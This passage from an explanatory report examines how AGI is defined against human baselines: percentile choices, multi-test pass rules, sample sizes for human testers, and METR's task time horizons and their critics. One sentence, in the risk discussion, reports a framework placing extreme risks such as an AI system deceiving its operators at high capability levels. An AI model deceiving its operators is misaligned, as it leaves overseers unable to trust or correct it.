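Restricting the comparison to skilled adults solves the problem with Hungarian, but the result then depends on who counts as skilled. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. But by their own rule, they should have compared it only with people who can draw, and the 90th percentile of that group is much harder to reach.

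The framework also doesn't specify the tasks, how many of them a system must master or, as Scientific American points out, how to establish the human skill levels. Morris and colleagues expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably not 100%, because individual people are inconsistent too and still count as generally intelligent. But they also say that testers can show a system is not AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and it can't. These statements are compatible only if a system may fail a few such tasks, and the paper doesn't specify how many.

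The scale is most useful for sorting out arguments between people who use the same word differently. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 essay by Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, argued that language models had already achieved generality. It compared them to ENIAC, the 1945 machine we now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though it was extremely slow. Morris and colleagues class this as a claim about Emerging AGI. They reply that models that write code or do mathematics unreliably are not yet good enough at those tasks for their generality to count.

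They put Legg's definition at Competent and OpenAI's at Exceptional. OpenAI's placement is debatable, since a Competent system could beat the median worker in most jobs and arguably meet OpenAI's definition.

### Anything that any person can do

The strictest standard is Legg's full AGI, a machine that can do whatever any human can do. Its supporters can argue that a few exceptional people produce the most important work of human intelligence, so a test that ignores their abilities leaves out much of what makes the species remarkable. On this view, "general" describes humanity as a whole, and it doesn't matter that no individual would pass.

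If AGI must match the best human at every task, the first machine to pass would be far more capable than any person, because a great mathematician is rarely also a great composer or a leading surgeon. Such a machine would be only one step below the Superhuman level, so this standard leaves very little room between AGI and superintelligence. Samotsvety's adversarial Turing test compromises between this standard and the ordinary person by using an opponent in the top 5% who can consult experts.

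In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) object to comparing AI with individuals at all, because they think human intelligence is essentially social and collective. The objection applies especially well to full AGI, since a new scientific theory usually depends on teachers, colleagues, libraries and instruments. If the standard is what humanity can do, the right comparison may be a research group, and the machine should then be free to work as a team of copies.

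### Choosing a standard for a purpose

The ordinary person seems the best standard for describing a mind. Someone asking whether a machine has the kind of flexible intelligence people have doesn't need to know whether it could win a Nobel Prize.

Forecasts of job losses need a comparison with people in each occupation. Morris and colleagues expect widespread job displacement at the Expert level, but the right percentile depends on prices and on what mistakes cost. Suppose the median clerk costs $5 per invoice and makes a mistake on 4% of them, while a machine costs $0.50 and makes a mistake on 6%, which puts it below the median. If each mistake costs $20 to fix, the total cost per invoice is

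clerk: $5 + 0.04 × $20 = $5.80

machine: $0.50 + 0.06 × $20 = $1.70.

The employer saves money by using the worse worker. But if each mistake costs $500, the clerk is cheaper, at $25 compared with $30.50 for the machine. The two cost the same when a mistake costs $225. Even a machine that is cheap and good enough may not replace anyone for years. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, says the effect of AGI on employment could depend on how fast firms adopt it, how fast its abilities grow and what regulations impede it.

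To judge how dangerous a system is, testers must compare it with the people who could do the harm in question. A percentile among all adults is almost useless for this. Few adults have studied chemistry beyond school, for example, so a system at the 99th percentile might know no more than a good undergraduate. An average across many abilities is no better, because one dangerous skill may be enough. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that a system could be dangerous long before it was generally intelligent if it became very good at chemical engineering before it became good at ethical reasoning.

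"Levels of AGI" places the most extreme risks, such as a system deceiving its operators, mostly at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels. Below Expert, it attributes the danger more to what people do with the system. It also separates ability from autonomy, since people can choose to use a very capable system only as a tool or an adviser. Judging the danger therefore requires knowing how people will use a system, as well as its percentile.

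Laws need their own standard too. Some government strategies and policies on AI already mention AGI, and Mitchell says in Scientific American that differences in its definition could change how they apply. The computer scientist Pei Wang thinks no regulation could fit all the definitions. Legislators would do better to name the ability that worries them in the law, include a test for it, and leave out the word AGI.

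### The same score against different people

After choosing a purpose, testers still have to decide who belongs in the reference population. Suppose all 10,000 adults in a town take a test on preparing tax returns, and an AI system scores 70 out of 100 on the same test.

| Reference population | People | Scoring below 70 | The AI's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 10,000 | 9,831 | 98th |
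| Adults who have prepared a tax return | 2,000 | 1,840 | 92nd |
| Accountants | 200 | 80 | 40th |
| Accountants with ten years' experience | 50 | 5 | 10th |

The system's answers are the same in every row. A newspaper could correctly report that it beats 98% of people, and an accountancy firm could correctly reply that it is worse than most of the firm's staff. GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam similarly dropped from the 90th to below the 50th when Martínez compared it only with people who had passed.

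The choice also affects the system's place on DeepMind's scale. The system is an Expert on this task if everyone who has prepared a tax return counts as skilled, but it is not even Competent if only accountants do. Both readings of "skilled" are reasonable, so anyone who reports a level should name the population.

Populations also change over time. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist quoted in Scientific American, notes that students who pass calculus today can do something that was completely out of reach for people a few hundred years ago, though he doesn't think this necessarily makes them more intelligent. A machine that did calculus moderately well would have ranked at the top of any population in 1600, and its percentile would fall wherever schooling improved, even if its abilities stayed the same.

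Changing how the baseline is calculated from human results can have a similar effect, as it did when ARC-AGI-3 switched from the second-best player to the median player among those who completed a level.

### How combining tests raises the bar

A modest standard on each test can add up to a very demanding one. Suppose a system must reach the human median on all ten tests in a battery. If people's scores on the ten tests are unrelated, the share of people who would pass is

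(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, so the real share would be higher. Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant Probabilities and the Attainment of Maxima on a Vertex*, give a formula for the case where scores are jointly normal and every pair of tests has the same correlation *ρ*. The chance that a person is above the median on all *n* tests is

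E[Φ(*Z*√(*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)))ⁿ].

Here *Z* is a random number from a standard normal distribution, Φ(*x*) is the chance that such a number is below *x*, and E means the average over *Z*. With a correlation of 0.5, the square root is 1. Φ(*Z*) is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, so the average of its *n*th power is 1/(*n* + 1). For ten tests that is 1 in 11.

The 11 comes from a simple model. Each person has a general score *G* and a separate score for each of the ten tests, all drawn independently from the same normal curve centered on zero. A person's result on a test is *G* plus the separate score for that test, so any two results have a correlation of 0.5. The person is above the median on a test when the separate score is higher than −*G*, and passes all ten tests when −*G* is lower than every separate score. Because −*G* and the ten separate scores are eleven independent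 draws from the same curve, −*G* has a 1 in 11 chance of being the lowest.

By the same reasoning, −*G* is equally likely to be in any of the eleven places in the order. One person in 11 therefore passes no tests, one in 11 passes exactly one, and so on up to ten. If the rule lets a system miss one test, the share of people who pass doubles to 2 in 11. If the rule requires only six of the ten, the share is 5 in 11.

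The alternative is to require a high enough average across the ten tests. The next table compares the two rules at higher thresholds. In the last column, scores are on a standard scale, and a person's average must reach the score that marks the given percentile on a single test.

| Threshold | All ten tests, scores unrelated | All ten tests, correlation 0.5 | Average of ten tests, correlation 0.5 |
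|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 2 |
| 90th percentile | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 600 | About 1 in 24 |
| 99th percentile | 1 in 10²⁰ | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 1,200 |

These figures show how rare a person who met the same standard would be. They don't predict how likely an AI system is to meet it. Real abilities aren't all equally correlated with one another, so the middle columns are only a guide.

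Even so, the table is a problem for anyone who chose the median because a definition of general intelligence should include ordinary people. If test scores correlate at 0.5, ten people in 11 would fail a standard that required the median on all ten tests. For half of people to pass, the pass mark on each test would have to drop to about the 14th percentile.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, all scored against the same population, and a system must reach the median on at least 90. In the same model, 11 of the 101 possible results would pass, so 11% of people would. The "skilled adults" standard on DeepMind's scale is even harder to meet because the comparison group can change with the task. A system might be compared with translators on one task, radiologists on the next and tax accountants on another. Nobody belongs to all those groups, so no individual would come close to being a "Competent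 AGI", even though every comparison is with a median worker.

Some scoring rules fall between requiring success on every test and averaging the scores. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines one that scores a system by the highest level it reaches on all but a fixed share of tasks. A system that scores 95 on nine tests and 20 on the tenth has an average of 87.5 and a worst score of 20. If Majumdar's rule ignores a tenth of the tasks, the system scores 95. With a second result of 20, the average drops only to 80, but the score under Majumdar's rule drops to 20. Because the rule ignores one low result but not two, a small change in the list of tests can change a system's score greatly.

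An average is good for tracking progress, since every improvement raises it. Requiring a pass on every test, as in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, is better for jobs in which one failure ruins the result, such as air traffic control, where excellent memory doesn't make up for poor attention. For most jobs the sensible rule is somewhere in between, because workers can avoid tasks they are bad at or get help from colleagues.

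### The case against a human threshold

Some critics reject every standard discussed so far. Majumdar calls "human-level intelligence" a sociological comparison and argues that it can't define AGI, because people differ enormously in culture, education and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on a list of tasks or how to weight them. In his framework, a claim that a system is generally intelligent has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, how to measure success, and how much time, computing and other resources the system may use.

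An invented example shows why the mix of tasks matters. Suppose an AI system succeeds at 95% of research tasks and 40% of tasks that involve a changing screen, while a typical office worker succeeds at 60% and 90%. If a share *w* of the tasks are research tasks, their overall success rates are

AI: 0.95*w* + 0.40(1 − *w*)

person: 0.60*w* + 0.90(1 − *w*).

The rates are equal when *w* is about 0.59. The AI is above human level in an office where 70% of the work is research, and below it in an office where half is.

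Majumdar also proves that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution of tasks can make a system no longer qualify as AGI. If a small change means replacing a few tasks, this affects only systems very close to the threshold, since replacing 1% of the tasks can lower an average success rate by at most one percentage point. The result matters more if every task changes slightly, for instance through rewording, because a model that depended on the original wording could then fail a large share of them.

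In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that even a fully specified score for general intelligence would be arbitrary. Someone could sort all mental tasks into types, weight each type, and calculate that a system's general intelligence is 3.56. But another scheme, about equally plausible, would give a very different number, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no principled way to choose between the two. They also ask why humans should be the standard, when apes presumably have general intelligence too despite being bad at human tasks such as spelling.

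Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people are specialised, using the chess champion Magnus Carlsen as an example. They say Carlsen seems brilliant at chess because other humans are bad at it, and that a program that beats him is no longer hard to write. In their view, people do well at tasks that mattered in evolution and don't notice how many tasks fall outside that range. Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that the brain is extremely general, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

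The psychologist Alison Gopnik says in Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural, because mental abilities can conflict. Young children's flexible, fast-changing minds help them learn quickly but make them poor long-term planners. If she is right, a system that matches adults at planning and children at learning would combine strengths that people have at different ages, unlike a typical human mind.

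These arguments show that "human-level" is incomplete by itself, but comparison with people can still be meaningful. A claim that a system outperforms the median accountant on a named tax test, with two hours and no internet access, specifies the tasks, the people and the resources, and satisfies most of Majumdar's conditions. Human standards are also appropriate for questions about people. For example, someone forecasting unemployment needs to know about the tasks that people are paid to do, even if those tasks are a small part of all possible problems.

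Chilson and Schwitzgebel's work creates a more specific problem for Legg's proposed test. Legg would accept a system as AGI if it passed all the typical human tasks and teams of people, given months and full access, could find no weak point. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect even the most capable AI to make some errors that few humans would make, and they argue that such errors don't by themselves show a lack of general intelligence. People would not survive a search like Legg's either. Someone with a 1% chance of failing each of 1,000 unrelated tasks would get through them all only

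0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.004%

of the time. A fairer rule would ask whether a system's failures are more frequent or more serious than a typical person's, and give the searchers equal time to look for human weak points.

### Measuring adaptation instead

Other proposals measure intelligence without a human pass mark. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would apply to any machine, however unlike a person. They add up the reward that an agent can expect in every environment a computer program could describe:

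universal intelligence = the sum of 2^(−*K*) × *V* over all environments,

where *V* is the expected reward in an environment and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. This gives a continuous scale with no point marked "human". But no procedure can calculate *K* for every environment, and its value depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter have therefore replaced the choice of tasks with a choice of language, and a practical test would still have to use a small sample of environments.

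Goldfeder and colleagues would measure how fast a system acquires new skills. Their goal is "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at anything people can do and also learn useful tasks that people can't. They think learning speed is easier to assess than a list of abilities, because the list of possible skills never ends. Measuring speed also allows for specialised systems. They see no reason why an AI that predicts protein structures should also do laundry, as long as each system can learn its own job quickly.

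Goldfeder and colleagues' definition differs from Chollet's mainly in the role it gives humans. Both concern how efficiently a system learns, but Chollet wants to use humans as the reference. Goldfeder and colleagues think human baselines are useful early on but later become a distraction, since some systems improve by playing against themselves and never imitate anyone. Their own definition still mentions humans, though. A system that has to exceed people at every human task must meet a threshold at least as high as full AGI, even if it may learn the tasks first. They also don't specify what makes a task useful, so the choice of tasks remains partly open.

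A test of adaptation would measure how much practice a system needs to reach a given level of skill, for example by comparing two systems as they learn the same unfamiliar job.

| | Practice tasks to reach 80% accuracy | Practice tasks to reach 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 | 1,000 |
| System B | 50 | 200 |

System A adapts faster if the target is 80%, but System B adapts faster if the target is 95%. The ranking could change again if the testers counted hours, electricity or money instead of practice tasks. A comparison of learning speed therefore has to specify the target and the unit as well as the tasks.

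Testing how well a system learns new skills can reveal a weakness that the other standards miss. A model might score above the median on every test in a battery because its training covered all of them, yet be unable to learn a new company's procedures. Morris and colleagues therefore require a general system to be able to learn new skills, and Burnell and colleagues include learning among their ten faculties. Both still compare systems with people. That comparison seems hard to avoid in practice, because an employer who hears that a system learned a job in 200 practice tasks will want to know how many a new recruit would need.

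## Measuring how well people do

Every human standard depends on testing people. For example, finding out how many practice tasks a new recruit needs means training and testing recruits. A percentile threshold is only as reliable as the sample it is based on. If a company places its model at the 90th percentile of accountants after testing six accountants, all friends of its staff, the figure means very little.

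### What studies leave out

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Kevin Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 studies that tested people for comparison with AI models. They concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims of "superhuman" performance. Many studies left out basic facts, such as who the participants were, why the researchers chose that number of people, and how uncertain the scores were. Wei and colleagues turned their recommendations into a checklist that covers a study from start to finish.

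| Stage | What the checklist asks of researchers |
|---|---|
| Design | Give people and AI the same questions, try out the instructions first, and test enough people |
| Recruitment | Define the population of interest and explain how the sample represents it |
| Testing | Control differences in conditions and effort, and check the quality of the answers |
| Analysis | Score people and AI by the same rules and report the uncertainty |
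| Documentation | Describe the participants and procedure, and share materials and data where possible |

Nobody seems to have applied this checklist to a newer set of studies, but related work suggests a similar conclusion. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a separate standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. Under this standard, developers should report how many people they tested, how they recruited them, what resources those people had and how the human test differed from the AI's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with the standard and found noticeable gaps, although the reports predated the standard.

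Poor statistics are a problem in benchmarks generally, not only in their human baselines. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 16% did any statistical testing. Without such testing, readers can't easily tell whether a gap between two scores is more than luck.

### What a small sample can support

Suppose researchers draw ten people at random from a population. Each has a 1 in 2 chance of scoring below the population's median. The range from the second-lowest to the second-highest score misses that median only if nine or ten of the people are on the same side of it, so the chance that the range covers it is

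1 − 2 × (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ = 97.9%.

The range can be wide. The ten adults who took the very hard test in this report's first example scored 4, 7, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 24, 28 and 55. From these scores, we can conclude with this confidence only that the population median is between 7 and 28. A machine that scored 20 would beat six of the ten adults but could easily be below the population median.

High percentiles need far more people. The chance that a random sample of *n* people includes anyone from the top 1% is

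1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is less than 10% for ten people and reaches 95% only at 299. The same arithmetic gives the smallest sample that can support a claim about an AI which beats everyone in it.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | People the AI must beat without a loss |
|---|---|
| Above the 50th percentile | 5 |
| Above the 90th | 29 |
| Above the 95th | 59 |
| Above the 99th | 299 |
| Above the 99.9th | 2,995 |

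If one person beats the AI, the sample needed for the 99th percentile rises from 299 to 473 people. Testing 299 people for one session each would cost roughly $39,000 at the rate ARC Prize paid its testers. ARC Prize's panels of about ten people per game are much too small to locate the top 1%.

These numbers hold only if the people tested are chosen at random. Testing more people from the same company or university makes the estimate more precise but not more representative.

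### Conditions that change people's scores

A test's human score can depend heavily on who is recruited. David Rein and colleagues (2023) wrote GPQA, a set of science questions with four answer choices each. Experts answered 65% correctly in their own fields. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, nine points above guessing, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. So web access doesn't necessarily make up for missing knowledge. The study didn't test the same people without the web, so it can't show how much searching helped.

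Pay affects effort, at least for some people. Uri Gneezy and colleagues (2019) gave American and Chinese high-school students a short mathematics test. Some students received $25 just before it and lost a dollar for each question they got wrong. The money made no difference in Shanghai, but the American students tried more questions and got more of them right. The researchers estimated that this extra effort would raise the United States from 36th to 19th in an international ranking. A human baseline taken from unpaid people may therefore understate what they can do.

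People also improve when they take a test again. In a 2007 meta-analysis covering more than 130,000 people, John Hausknecht and colleagues found an average gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation on tests of cognitive ability, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. AI developers are usually familiar with a benchmark's format before they report a score, but the people who take it for comparison are often seeing it for the first time, as the students who set OSWorld's human score were.

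The time limit can even determine whether people or AI agents score higher. In *RE-Bench* (2024), Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues compared AI agents with human experts on seven machine-learning research tasks. With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as much as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, divided among several attempts, the experts scored about twice as much as the best agents. Newer agents would do better, but reporting only the two-hour or only the 32-hour result would still mislead. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) uses this benchmark as an example of why researchers should state the resources each side had.

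Fatigue seems to matter less over an ordinary school day. Hans Henrik Sievertsen and colleagues (2016) studied about two million school tests in Denmark and found that scores fell by 0.9% of a standard deviation for each hour later in the day and rose by 1.7% of a standard deviation after a break of 20 to 30 minutes. Effects this small would be undetectable in most human baselines, although a tester who spends eight hours debugging one program may tire much more.

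Dropping people who fail has a much larger effect. When Solim LeGris and colleagues (2024) gave the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 to 1,729 people recruited online, participants solved 64% of the public evaluation set on average, but 99% of those puzzles were solved by at least one person. Both figures come from the same answers, and an AI that scored 80% would be well above the first and well below the second. ARC-AGI-3's scoring has a similar effect because its baseline leaves out players who did not complete a level.

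### Equal conditions and normal working conditions

The fair conditions for comparing people with AI depend on the question. If the question is which has more of some ability, both should get the same instructions, tools and number of attempts, as Burnell and colleagues recommend. If an employer wants to know which would do a job better, both should work as they normally do.

| | Equal conditions | Normal working conditions |
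|---|---|---|
| Time | The same limit | The deadline each would have in the job |
| Tools | The same set for both | Whatever each normally uses |
| Attempts | The same number, with the same feedback | As many as the employer would pay for |
| Knowledge of the project | The same briefing | An employee's experience, and any records the AI can read |
| What the result shows | Who is better at this task with these resources | Who would do the work better or more cheaply |

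A comparison between people and models can be unfair to either side if one has resources the other lacks, as when a lawyer without books is compared with a model that can search the web, or a model with its memory switched off with people who can use theirs.

Differences in the number of attempts allowed cause the most confusion when comparing people with AI. An AI with a 20% chance of success on each independent try solves 89% of problems within ten tries, so it looks far better than a person who has a 50% chance but gets only one try. With ten tries at the same odds, the person would solve 99.9%. Testers can give the person and the AI the same number of tries or accept only one final answer from each.

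Testers must also decide whether to allow code tools. Banning calculators for both sides makes sense in a test of mental arithmetic, but in a test of data analysis it would make the person's work very slow and unlike how people actually do it. If the AI can run programs, the people it is compared with should be able to as well, and they should know how to program.

A large computing budget is harder to match, because an hour of human work and an hour of computing have very different costs. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR proposes to convert both into money. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value than the person below that budget and worse value above it.

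METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed. At $150 an hour that comes to

16 × $150 = $2,400,

or about $2,500 in METR's rounded figures. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from nothing to $3,300. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The human cost is the weak part, because it comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates. If people really needed only eight hours per 1%, the AI models would compare much less favourably.

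### Rating tasks by how long people take

METR's best-known measure rates each task by how long skilled people take to complete it, rather than ranking an AI among people by percentile. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. That length is human working time, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

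To get a task's length, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They usually receive the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take one, two and four hours, the task's length is

(1 × 2 × 4)^(1/3) = 2 hours.

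The AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and *b* = 1, the agent should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks. With *b* = 0.5, the tasks have to be as short as seven and a half minutes for the same success rate.

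A model with a two-hour horizon can succeed consistently at some two-hour tasks and fail consistently at others, rather than having an even chance at each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes in METR's earlier measurements. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How reliable the human times are

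Most task lengths are based on very few people. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, counts 286 successful human attempts at 97 of the original tasks, or about three per task. METR recruited these people largely through its staff's professional contacts. Witkin also objects that METR paid them by the hour, at $50 to $100, so slower workers earned more.

The pay scheme was less perverse than that suggests, because METR also offered bonuses for speed. The person who finished a task fastest received a bonus equal to the full hourly rate multiplied by the average time on the task. At $100 an hour and an average of two hours, the bonus would be $200, while working half an hour longer would earn only $50. But the bonus gives people little reason to hurry if they don't expect to be the fastest. Witkin's objection to the sample is stronger, because three acquaintances of METR's staff can't represent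 all software engineers.

METR also leaves failed attempts out of the average, including those of people who ran out of time after eight hours. Suppose four people would need 5, 7, 9 and 12 hours. Only the first two finish, so the recorded length is 5.9 hours, while the geometric mean of all four times is 7.8. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the AI models' horizons by 28–47%.

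METR thinks its times are too long because its testers have never seen the project before, whereas a professional at work knows the code and the colleagues who wrote it. A two-hour task is therefore closer to two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer. This bias runs in the opposite direction to the one described above, and nobody knows whether they cancel out.

The figures become even more fragile when the comparison includes the human failure rate. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* estimates the task length at which people become more reliable than the AI. With METR's testers, that length was the absurd 444 billion minutes, or about 844,000 years. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, it would drop to 35.9 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The doubling is an assumption, but the example shows how much a few unmotivated testers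 could change the result.

Long tasks are the hardest to measure. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people at least eight hours. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Changes to the collection and some of the software around it raised GPT-5's measured horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered that of one GPT-4 version from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes.

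Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR (2026) calculated in March that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and could double their 80% horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as human time increases. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty for AI barely changed between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

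The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons. If every recorded human time were double the true time, correcting the error would halve every model's horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. METR found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and about four months for models released since 2023. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error as large as the typical difference between individual testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that grows with task length could still distort the trend. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and progress would look slower than it was.

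### The method in late 2026

By spring 2026 the tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models reliably. Understanding AI reports a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

AI agents do much worse on ordinary work than on METR's tidy, automatically marked tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 agents at OpenAI finished 46% of these tasks without human help, up from 23% in March. The rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. These figures suggest a 50% horizon of roughly two hours.

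In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a similar comparison at 80% reliability. He puts the horizon for real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of that gap arises because an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times faster than METR's testers. If the difference is tenfold, a factor of three or four remains, which may reflect vague goals and other complications that the benchmark leaves out. The human times at OpenAI are also estimates, so neither figure can be used to correct the other precisely.

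METR updated its method on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a post whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In another, the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

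Human time is a less natural measure for work such as designing a test. Two researchers can each spend a week on the task, and only one may produce something useful. The time alone doesn't determine which result the AI has to match, so METR still needs people to judge their quality.
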